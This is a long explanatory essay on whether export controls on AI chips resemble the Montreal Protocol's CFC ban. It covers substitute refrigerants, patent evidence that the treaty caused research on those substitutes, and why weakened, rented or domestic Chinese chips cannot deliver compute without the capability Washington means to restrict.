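# Why restricted AI chips have no harmless substitute, and whether export controls slow Chinese AI or speed Chinese chipmaking

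## CFCs, AI chips and the limits placed on each

Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments cut and later ended production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The US chip controls are export rules, most dating from 2022 or later, that limit China's access to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and to the machines that make those chips. In both cases, governments restricted a useful product because of the effects of using it. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with gases that did little or no damage to ozone, but a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy an American chip needs another chip, and any chip good enough for the purpose would give it the capability that Washington wanted to withhold.

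### Ozone and the 1987 treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. All the ozone would form a layer only about three millimetres thick if spread over the ground, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a primer from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

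Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foams and industrial cleaning. CFCs suited these uses partly because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they reach the ozone layer. According to *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, rain does not wash CFCs out of the lower air and almost nothing there breaks them down, so they build up until air currents carry them into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light then splits the molecules and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom is not used up when it breaks apart an ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of them. The process ends only when the air sinks again and rain removes the chlorine. The main ozone-depleting gases stay in the atmosphere for about one to 100 years,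 so some of what leaked from refrigerators in the 1980s is still there.

Scientists identified the threat CFCs posed to the ozone layer in 1974, in work that won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1985, researchers discovered the "ozone hole", an unexpected and severe thinning over Antarctica each spring. That year governments also signed the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement that committed them to research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987 and took effect at the start of 1989.

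The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1990, first required countries to halve their consumption of CFCs in stages. They had to freeze it at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by its power to destroy ozone. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They could cancel the cut to 50% by a two-thirds majority vote, if that majority also accounted for two-thirds of the members' consumption.

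Instead, the members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production altogether, by 2000 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. UNEP's *Annex A*, the timetable now in force, keeps the 1996 and 2010 deadlines and allows exemptions for essential uses.

The later decisions mattered more for the ozone layer than the original one. NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* projects that the 1987 terms and the London amendment together would only slow the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, and that the first decline would come with Copenhagen. Human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022, and NOAA expects the stratosphere to return to its 1980 condition around 2066. Weather made the ozone loss of 2026 worse, but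 NOAA (2026) still considers the long-term recovery on track.

### The parts of an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series are examples. The finished device, though called a chip, is a package of several pieces of silicon, or dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes the main parts.

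The logic die does the calculating. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run and whether data reaches them in time. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package, as Nvidia does with two in its Blackwell generation.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies, sits beside the logic die. A model's numbers must move repeatedly from memory to the logic die, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Stacking fits more memory next to the processor, and thousands of tiny wires carry the data between them. HBM is also the expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that, for the chips of four large American designers, memory rose from 52% to 63% of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while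 logic dies accounted for only about 13% to 14%.

Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the leading method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), in which both sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Packaging was the main bottleneck in the supply of AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025.

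Very few companies can do any of this at the highest level. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's accelerators but do not manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of capacity for the most advanced logic and essentially all CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI. HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's nearest counterparts are Huawei for design, SMIC for logic dies and CXMT for memory. To be self-sufficient in AI chips, a country needs its own designs, factories, memory and factory equipment. Huawei designed its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea inside it.

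A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, such as "7-nanometre" or "3-nanometre". The number is a label and need not match the length of any part of the chip. Transistor density is a better way to compare nodes. Epoch AI gives about 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, the 3-nanometre-class TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, and 113 million for SMIC's best mass-production process, which is a 7-nanometre one. A designer using N3P can therefore fit roughly twice as much circuitry into the same area. A company with an older node can make its dies bigger instead, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, and the share of usable dies falls steeply as the area grows.

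Lithography is the step that prints a chip's circuits. A machine projects light in the pattern of the circuit onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the shorter the wavelength, the finer the lines it can print. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the advanced models. Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. A factory with only DUV machines can still print very fine patterns by splitting each one across several exposures. SMIC relies on this technique, called multipatterning, for its 7-nanometre chips. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

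### The chip controls

Before 2018 the United States let its companies sell China a wide range of chips, tools and services. Those sales earned the companies revenue and also helped China to build up some competitive capabilities of its own, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out. The main restrictions since then are these:

- 2019: The Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered. The machine never went to China.
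- May 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that suppliers may not provide with American goods and technology without a licence. In 2020 the department extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, and Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer.
- December 2020: SMIC went onto the same list. The department said it would generally refuse licences for equipment that SMIC would need specifically for nodes of 10 nanometres and below.
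- October 2022: The first general rules for the whole of China covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, whoever the buyer was. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from a Washington think tank, notes that later rounds added more kinds of chip, design tool and machine. One of these, in October 2023, caught the slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers.
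- December 2024: New rules covered HBM, including memory from South Korean factories, along with more chipmaking equipment and about 140 more companies.
- January 2026: The department relaxed the rules for one class of chip, Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, which exporters may now sell to China if they get a licence for the sale.

Allies play a large part in these controls because most chipmaking machines are not American. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that Washington has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict chipmaking equipment, and that the controls now extend to remote use of computing power through the cloud.

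The relaxation of 2026 began in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the terms. Officials' default had been to refuse such sales, but they now consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Exports may not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

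Under the January rule, a chip must be below two limits to avoid the presumption of refusal. Its total processing performance must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 meets both limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 fails both. It can do 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 54,000, and its bandwidth is 8,000 gigabytes per second. The rule also did not ease the restrictions on EUV machines, and in 2026 Epoch AI still counted the limits on lithography among the main things holding SMIC back.

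### What counts as a harmless substitute

A harmless substitute does the restricted product's job for its user without the harm that the restriction targets. Two families of chemicals replaced CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do the same work in refrigerators, foams and solvents, but they contain hydrogen, so most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. According to NOAA, they do 88% to 98% less damage to ozone, weight for weight, than CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone.

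So HFCs meet the definition and HCFCs come close. "Harmless" here refers only to the harm the treaty targeted, which was ozone depletion. Many HFCs warm the climate, so governments agreed at Kigali in 2016 to cut them back too, as UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. But nobody had to choose between refrigeration and the ozone layer, because the damage came from the gas rather than from refrigeration itself.

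With AI chips, the job is much harder to separate from the harm, because buyers want the computing power that the controls are meant to limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security says one purpose of its conditions is to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. A Chinese chip that did everything the H200 does would be an excellent substitute for buyers, but the bureau would see it as a failure of the policy. Under American licensing rules, officials may review certain applications case by case when a foreign product outside the controls performs the same function as a restricted item, since a refusal would then deny the buyer little.

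UNEP's account and the treaty's text don't settle whether ozone policy depended on having a harmless substitute. UNEP credits the fall in ozone-depleting gases both to compliance with the treaty and to the substitutes that industry developed, but doesn't say which came first. In one article of the treaty, members promised to help developing countries get "environmentally safe alternative substances", which suggests that these existed or soon would. But in another they agreed to cooperate on research into "possible alternatives", which suggests that the search was still under way.

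The second question is what a restriction does when no harmless substitute exists. China may have less computing power while the controls last. Or the controls may give Chinese chipmakers a captive market and a reason to build the chips that Chinese customers would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia.

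## Whether substitutes for CFCs existed before the treaty

In the popular account of the Montreal Protocol, governments could ban CFCs because industry already had substitutes. *The New York Times* gave this in 2002 as a large part of the reason the treaty succeeded. If that account is right, the ozone case offers little guidance on restricting a product that has no good substitute. But some of the people who negotiated or studied the treaty say that governments set the limits first, and companies then did the research that made the limits affordable.

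### Two accounts of what came first

American chemical companies dropped their opposition to international limits on CFCs in 1986. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) tentatively attributes the change to their progress on safe substitutes. He also allows for other motives, including public relations and the hope of beating foreign rivals in a new market. European officials speculated at the time that American producers had secretly developed substitutes. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) cites Sunstein and the economist Geoffrey Heal for the view that substitutes were already available during the negotiations, or that a breakthrough had won industry over.

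Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagrees in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). He told the US Senate that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best technology available. He argued that the negotiators made research into alternatives profitable by making it certain that the market for CFCs would shrink, and that the chemical industry's race for substitutes followed the signing. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives came to a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. Benedick had an obvious interest in crediting the treaty, and Dugoua points out that his book supported the claim only with articles from a newspaper and a trade magazine.

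The view that substitutes came first has some theory behind it. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett published a model in which countries form large environmental treaties only when cooperation is cheap. Each of N identical countries decides how much pollution to cut. It pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with everyone else, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. Let *a* be the total cut beyond which nobody gains anything more. Let *γ* be the ratio between how steeply each country's costs rise as it cuts more and how steeply the world's benefit from further cuts falls. Then:

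- countries acting separately make a total cut of a / (1 + γ);
- countries cooperating fully make a total cut of aN / (N + γ).

If *γ* is 0.05, 100 countries achieve about 95% of *a* acting separately and almost 100% acting together, so a treaty adds little. If *γ* is 5, they achieve 17% separately and 95% together. A treaty would then be very valuable, but each member could save so much by leaving that no large group would stay together. Dugoua summarizes Barrett's conclusion as saying that such treaties appear only when countries don't really need them. Economists have often used the Montreal Protocol as the standard example.

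The official American figures fit this reading. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin cancers. Sunstein reports that the same cuts would have brought the United States $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country had joined. But the low cost estimate doesn't show that substitutes existed in 1987, because the agency could have expected cheap ones to arrive by the 1990s.

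### What industry could replace in 1987

CFCs had many uses, and spray cans were the easiest to give up. Aerosol products made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. A pump spray or a roll-on deodorant did the same job without any new chemistry, at little or no extra cost. American consumers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half before the government acted. When the EPA banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, the remaining business fell by nearly 95%.

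Willi and colleagues think that companies could have replaced far more CFCs this easily. They modelled a world that had acted in 1975, using technology they think was within reach at the time. In that world, manufacturers almost eliminate CFCs from aerosols, halve their use in closed-cell foam and stop using CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. But some of the technologies behind these assumptions date from after the treaty. In January 1988, AT&T announced a replacement for CFC-113 based on compounds from citrus fruit and trees. It had begun the research a year earlier because it expected the treaty. German manufacturers announced a way to halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam in December 1989. These cases suggest that some alternatives were easy to find once a company looked, but they don't show that companies already had them in 1987.

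Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a chemical with nearly the same properties as CFCs, and chemists knew which kinds of molecules to consider. A molecule of CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Patents on chemicals of this kind go back to the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, though it did not suit every use. HFC-134a, which later became the preferred refrigerant for car air conditioners, took longer to develop. DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, identified it as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet. Nobody produced it commercially until after the treaty.

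Most of the companies' remaining work was learning to make the substitutes cheaply in bulk, testing whether they were toxic and how they behaved in the atmosphere, and adapting equipment designed for CFCs. Compressor oil could also be a problem. Patents that mentioned the substitutes rarely dealt with lubricants before 1987, but many did afterwards. Dugoua calls these chemicals "new-to-the-industry" rather than "new-to-the-world". People who disagree about whether substitutes existed are often describing the same molecules at this stage of development.

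A few uses had no early replacement. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug, and changing the propellant meant reformulating the medicine. The most cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an inhaler mixture of HFC-134a and salbutamol, a common asthma drug. Halons, bromine-based relatives of CFCs, were hard to replace in some fire-fighting systems, such as those on aircraft. The 1987 treaty halved CFCs but only froze halons, starting in 1992. When the members later banned both, they allowed exemptions for essential uses, which had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. The exemptions let governments set a date for the ban without waiting for substitutes in the hardest cases.

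### Why companies stopped their research around 1981

Some manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, when further regulation seemed likely. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy, the company's scientists had identified several candidates by the end of the decade, but all were too toxic or too costly. Around 1981 the manufacturers ended these programmes. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal.

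The threat of regulation had also faded. In 1980 the EPA proposed limits on CFC uses other than aerosols, but industry blocked them, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for new rules. The science also looked less alarming after reports from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected loss of ozone from earlier estimates of 10% to 15% to between 2% and 4%. World production of CFCs stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. DuPont later said in a position statement that it had thought there was time to wait for better science.

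By the early 1980s, companies had candidate substitutes, some test results and at least one patented process, but had set the work aside. They would not finish it without customers, and customers would keep buying CFCs, which were cheaper, unless governments restricted them.

This helps explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986. The discovery of the ozone hole had revived public concern, and two of DuPont's scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Managers also expected strict American regulation that would leave foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC business, announced that the company had reviewed and updated its earlier research and would share its assessment of the workable substitutes with the EPA and its customers.

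The change also suited DuPont's business. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, partly because the American aerosol ban had left the industry with too much capacity. DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs, with fewer competitors able to make them. Customers could absorb the increase because the coolant was only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But they would all have to stop buying CFCs at about the same time, and only governments could make that happen. By then, industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years.

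This history supports part of Sunstein's argument. DuPont's earlier research made it more willing to accept limits, and its support helped the treaty negotiations. But DuPont's prospective profits from substitutes depended on the limits, so the substitutes can't have been an independent reason why the limits cost little. Sunstein himself notes that American producers were keener to develop substitutes if they could count on an international market.

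### Patents and articles before and after 1987

Economists call research prompted by a restriction or a price rise *induced innovation*. The idea goes back to John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. Later economists extended the theory to regulation, which can make a product costly or impossible to use, and some now apply it to the US chip controls. If the theory holds for CFCs, work on substitutes should have increased after governments signed the treaty, and increased more than work on similar chemicals the treaty did not affect.

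Dugoua tested this with 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from a December 1988 international report on how possible substitutes would behave in the environment, and two came from histories of the treaty. She collected every English name for each molecule (HCFC-22 alone has 39 others) and searched for them in the text of American patents and articles from a large collection of scientific journals. At least one substitute appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Few of these documents date from before 1987, and the yearly numbers rise steeply afterwards.

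A rise alone could reflect a general boom in chemical research, so Dugoua compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law regulates because they are dangerous to breathe or harm the environment. These pollutants have many of the same kinds of industrial use as the substitutes but no connection with ozone. She left out three that companies had proposed as CFC replacements, then chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987.

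Her main method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

If the pollutants had also gained many patents after 1987, the subtraction would have removed that general growth. The calculation assumes that the two groups would have stayed on similar paths without the treaty, and they had moved roughly in parallel before it. Dugoua also adjusted for the subjects covered in the documents about each molecule, in case demand had grown for certain kinds of product.

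Between 1988 and 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than it would have otherwise, an increase of almost 400% on the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Each also appeared in about 13 more articles a year up to 1995, compared with a pre-treaty average of 2.2. Dugoua gives the increase in articles as 500% in her introduction and 576% in her detailed results. The effect becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

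One weakness of this method is that it counts some patents more than once. More than a third of the patents that mention a substitute mention several, and each mention adds to the total for a different molecule. In a second test, Dugoua therefore treated all 14 molecules as one, so that each document counted once, and used the *synthetic control* method. Instead of a plain average of the comparison chemicals, this method uses a weighted average, with the weights chosen so that the combination tracks the substitutes as closely as possible before the treaty. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect:

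effect in year t = substitutes in year t − (w₁ × pollutant 1 + w₂ × pollutant 2 + …) in year t

She fitted the weights on data up to 1985 so that anticipation of the treaty could not influence them. She estimated that the treaty added 84 patents and 49 articles a year, increases of about 135% and 180%. As a check, she repeated the exercise for each comparison chemical as if the treaty had applied to it, and few of the resulting estimates were as large as the original. The lower percentages are safer to quote, though both methods point to a large increase.

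The figures come from a working paper dated 18 June 2023. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the study three days later and published it in 2025. Dugoua (2025) draws the same conclusion in the abstract, that the treaty increased research on alternatives and that it is wrong to say substitutes were readily available.

Patents could still mislead if companies had finished their inventions earlier and kept them secret. But the signing of the treaty in September 1987 would have given those companies a strong reason to file at once. Several companies were working on the same molecules, and whoever filed first could shut out the others. Secrecy also protected inventions poorly, because rivals could analyse a chemical once it was on sale and suppliers had to test substitutes with their customers. Secret inventions should therefore have produced a burst of patent applications within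 a few months. In Dugoua's monthly counts, applications instead rose gradually over the next two years, much as one would expect if companies were still doing the research.

Of the 566 companies that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43% of the patents. If the newcomers had been holding back many old inventions, the timing of their patents would have shown some sign of it. But DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, filed some patents within weeks of the signing, and other inventors later cited these heavily. Dugoua accepts that the two companies probably had a head start on some technologies. A summary of the study for decision-makers dates "almost all" of the innovation on substitutes to the period after the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with DuPont's work in the 1970s.

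Other things also changed around the time of the treaty. In March 1988 an international scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, including over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Comparing CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants controls well for general trends in chemistry but poorly for news about ozone, which affected only the substitutes. To test whether consumer pressure drove the research, Dugoua looks separately at six substitutes with purely industrial uses. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply, so consumers were probably not the cause. But chemical companies could read the scientific reports and conclude that stricter rules were coming. Her estimate is best understood as the effect of the whole period of international regulation, including the later amendments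 and the national laws that implemented them.

Even with that qualification, the size of the increase in patents is plausible. An earlier study estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. If prices rose that much, the 135% increase in patents means that patenting rose by roughly 0.14% to 0.27% for each 1% rise in price. This is within the range of 0.06% to 0.35% found in research on energy prices and energy-saving inventions.

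### The climate cost of the substitutes

Both families of substitute also drew environmental objections. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, despite their slight effect on ozone. It warned Congress that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment. Congress still set limits on HCFCs in 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22.

The objection to HFCs was their effect on the climate. Weight for weight, HFC-134a traps much more heat than carbon dioxide, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that some car industry executives were already worried about its long-term future by the mid-1990s. The old chemicals were generally worse. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the climate as much as 10,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 1,780 for a tonne of HCFC-22. Willi and colleagues cite an estimate that the Montreal Protocol cut greenhouse emissions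 by five times as much as full compliance with the first round of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have. But HFC use grew as CFCs disappeared, which led to the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

Governments could accept these flaws because they could correct them later. HFCs in refrigerators did not damage the ozone layer, and when their contribution to global warming became a concern, engineers could look for another coolant.

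### How much the treaty owed to substitutes

The claim that substitutes made the treaty possible is most convincing for the 1987 terms. Companies could halve CFC consumption over more than a decade with methods they already had or could quickly adopt. European countries could follow the United States in giving up most CFC aerosols, and users everywhere could recycle coolant and stop leaks. Dugoua describes the cost of reducing CFCs as low and flat for much of the way, then increasingly steep and uncertain, and the first cuts were on the flat part. For the remaining cuts, negotiators had a short list of promising molecules and industry's estimate that developing them would take five years. This gave them reason for confidence, but the technology was not yet ready.

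American negotiators wanted cuts of 95% but had to settle for 50%. By 1990, after three years of research and much worse news about ozone, governments agreed to a full phase-out. Dugoua explains this by adding induced innovation to Barrett's model. If each round of cuts makes the next one cheaper, *γ* falls over time, and countries can eventually agree on targets that they would have rejected at the start. The treaty's design helped by requiring members to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using new technical and economic information (UNEP 1989, draft assessment). Its restrictions on trade with non-members also gave companies some assurance that competitors outside the treaty would not undercut them with cheap CFCs.

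Falling costs don't fully explain the stricter targets, because the scientific case also became much stronger in the same three years. But the research on substitutes does seem to have followed the restriction. MIT Technology Review reports that DuPont, by its own account, spent $500 million on substitutes in the years after the treaty, and by the early 1990s it and its rivals were supplying them to makers of refrigerators and air conditioners. The companies with the most to lose from a ban on CFCs were also the best placed to replace them, and by selling substitutes they helped governments get what they wanted from the treaty.

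## Why an adequate substitute for advanced compute is not harmless

DuPont could remove most or all of the chlorine from its refrigerants without losing the cooling, and sell the result with the approval of the governments that had restricted CFCs. Huawei is in the opposite position, because the better its chips replace Nvidia's, the less the American controls achieve.

### The argument in steps

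People who work on AI policy call computing power *compute*. The case against a harmless substitute for it runs as follows:

1. The US government wants to limit China's ability to train and run powerful AI models.
2. Chinese companies want advanced chips in order to train and run powerful AI models.
3. A substitute is adequate only if it lets them do this about as well.
4. So an adequate substitute gives China the ability that the US government wants to limit.

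The first step is the most open to dispute. Most descriptions of the policy give it a broader aim than preventing a side effect of the chips or a few unusual uses. If Washington's concern were that narrow, engineers might be able to remove the danger and keep the rest. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the aim of the 2022 rules as maximizing America's advantage in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

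The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has also tried to restrict AI models as well as hardware. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added controls on the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and rescinded most of it in November 2026. Still, a government would restrict such a file only if it was worried about what the model can do. A comparable ozone treaty would have had to limit refrigeration itself, rather than just the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

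A product's usefulness to a Chinese buyer and the harm that Washington fears from it both rise with the compute it supplies. A substitute that is nearly as useful as the original must supply nearly as much compute, so the feared harm is nearly as great. Refrigerants are different because their usefulness depends on how they carry heat, while their harm depends on how much chlorine reaches the stratosphere. A chemist can change one without much changing the other.

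The table below gives each product a score out of 10. The scores are illustrative, not measurements, and for the two refrigerants "harm" means only ozone loss.

| Product | Usefulness to the buyer | Harm feared by the restricting state |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 10 | 10 |
| HFC-134a | 9 | 0 |
| Top AI chip | 10 | 10 |
| Weakened export chip | 4 | 4 |
| Domestic Chinese chip | 6 | 6 |

The equal scores for each chip are an assumption, so the table illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. Refuting the argument would require a form of compute that scores high on usefulness and low on harm, as HFC-134a does. The four obvious candidates are weakened chips, rented chips, chips with built-in limits, and better algorithms.

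### Weakened export chips

Nvidia has designed several chips to comply with American export limits, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, describes what the company removed from each. The rules of October 2022 set limits on arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia left the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 roughly unchanged, slowed the links, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. Slower links hinder training because a large model is spread over many chips that must keep exchanging results. But ChinaTalk calls these chips "barely downgraded" and attributes this to the design of the rules. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before Washington restricted them too.

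The H20, which followed, was a more serious attempt to separate one use from another. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth, which makes it poor at training and good at *inference*, the running of a finished model. When a model writes an answer, it often does little arithmetic for each number it reads from memory, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving models to users. Chinese buyers had acquired about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. These equal only about 224,000 H100s in rated arithmetic, but that measure understates their capacity for inference.

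The H20 would be a nearly harmless substitute if Washington feared only the training of new models, but by McGuire's account the US government also aims to limit China's ability to run models at scale. There is good reason for this, because a government worried about Chinese surveillance or cyberattacks has to care how many copies of a model China can run, as well as how good the model is.

Beijing also blocked imports of the H20 when Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell it. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain stronger chips, since Chinese companies were so short of compute that any American chip would have helped. Washington then offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, but Beijing was slow to accept. In July 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was about to allow limited purchases, which analysts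 saw as temporary relief for a shortage of training compute, with self-sufficiency still the goal. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

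If Beijing had refused the H20 only to get a better offer, it would have had little reason to ration the better chip. Bargaining may explain part of the refusal, but Beijing also seems unwilling to let its companies rely heavily on American chips, even good ones.

### Rented cloud computing

A company can also rent chips and use them over the internet. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers this more than sufficient for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. A military would still need its own chips for autonomous weapons or for decisions during a battle. A Chinese laboratory can therefore do most of its work on rented chips instead of bought ones, and it can rent newer chips than it could legally import.

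Chinese companies have rented advanced chips on a large scale. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal when he wrote in May 2026, and would have been even if the data centres had been in the United States.

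Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, out of about 2.8 million from all sources. That would make renting China's largest single source of compute, slightly ahead of domestic chips. The estimate comes from a simulation that assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, added an allowance for undiscovered ones and repeatedly drew random values.

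*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out and chips reserved for American frontier laboratories. China could reach 9 million only by renting every remaining chip. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. King's estimate therefore roughly agrees with the narrower one, but both rely on much the same kind of press reports and company statements.

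ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's examples. Delays matter most between chips training the same model, and those chips can all be in one building in Malaysia while the engineers work from Beijing.

So most of the harm that Washington fears remains when a laboratory rents chips, and some of it continues after the lease ends. Once a laboratory has trained a model on rented chips, it can download the weights and run the model at home, and the owner of the chips can't take the model back by ending the contract.

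American officials now treat renting chips much like buying them. BIS (2026) said that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, brings the protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the main test is whether an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. If so, it needs a licence. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 220 B300s. INF Tech's cluster would be several times over the limit.

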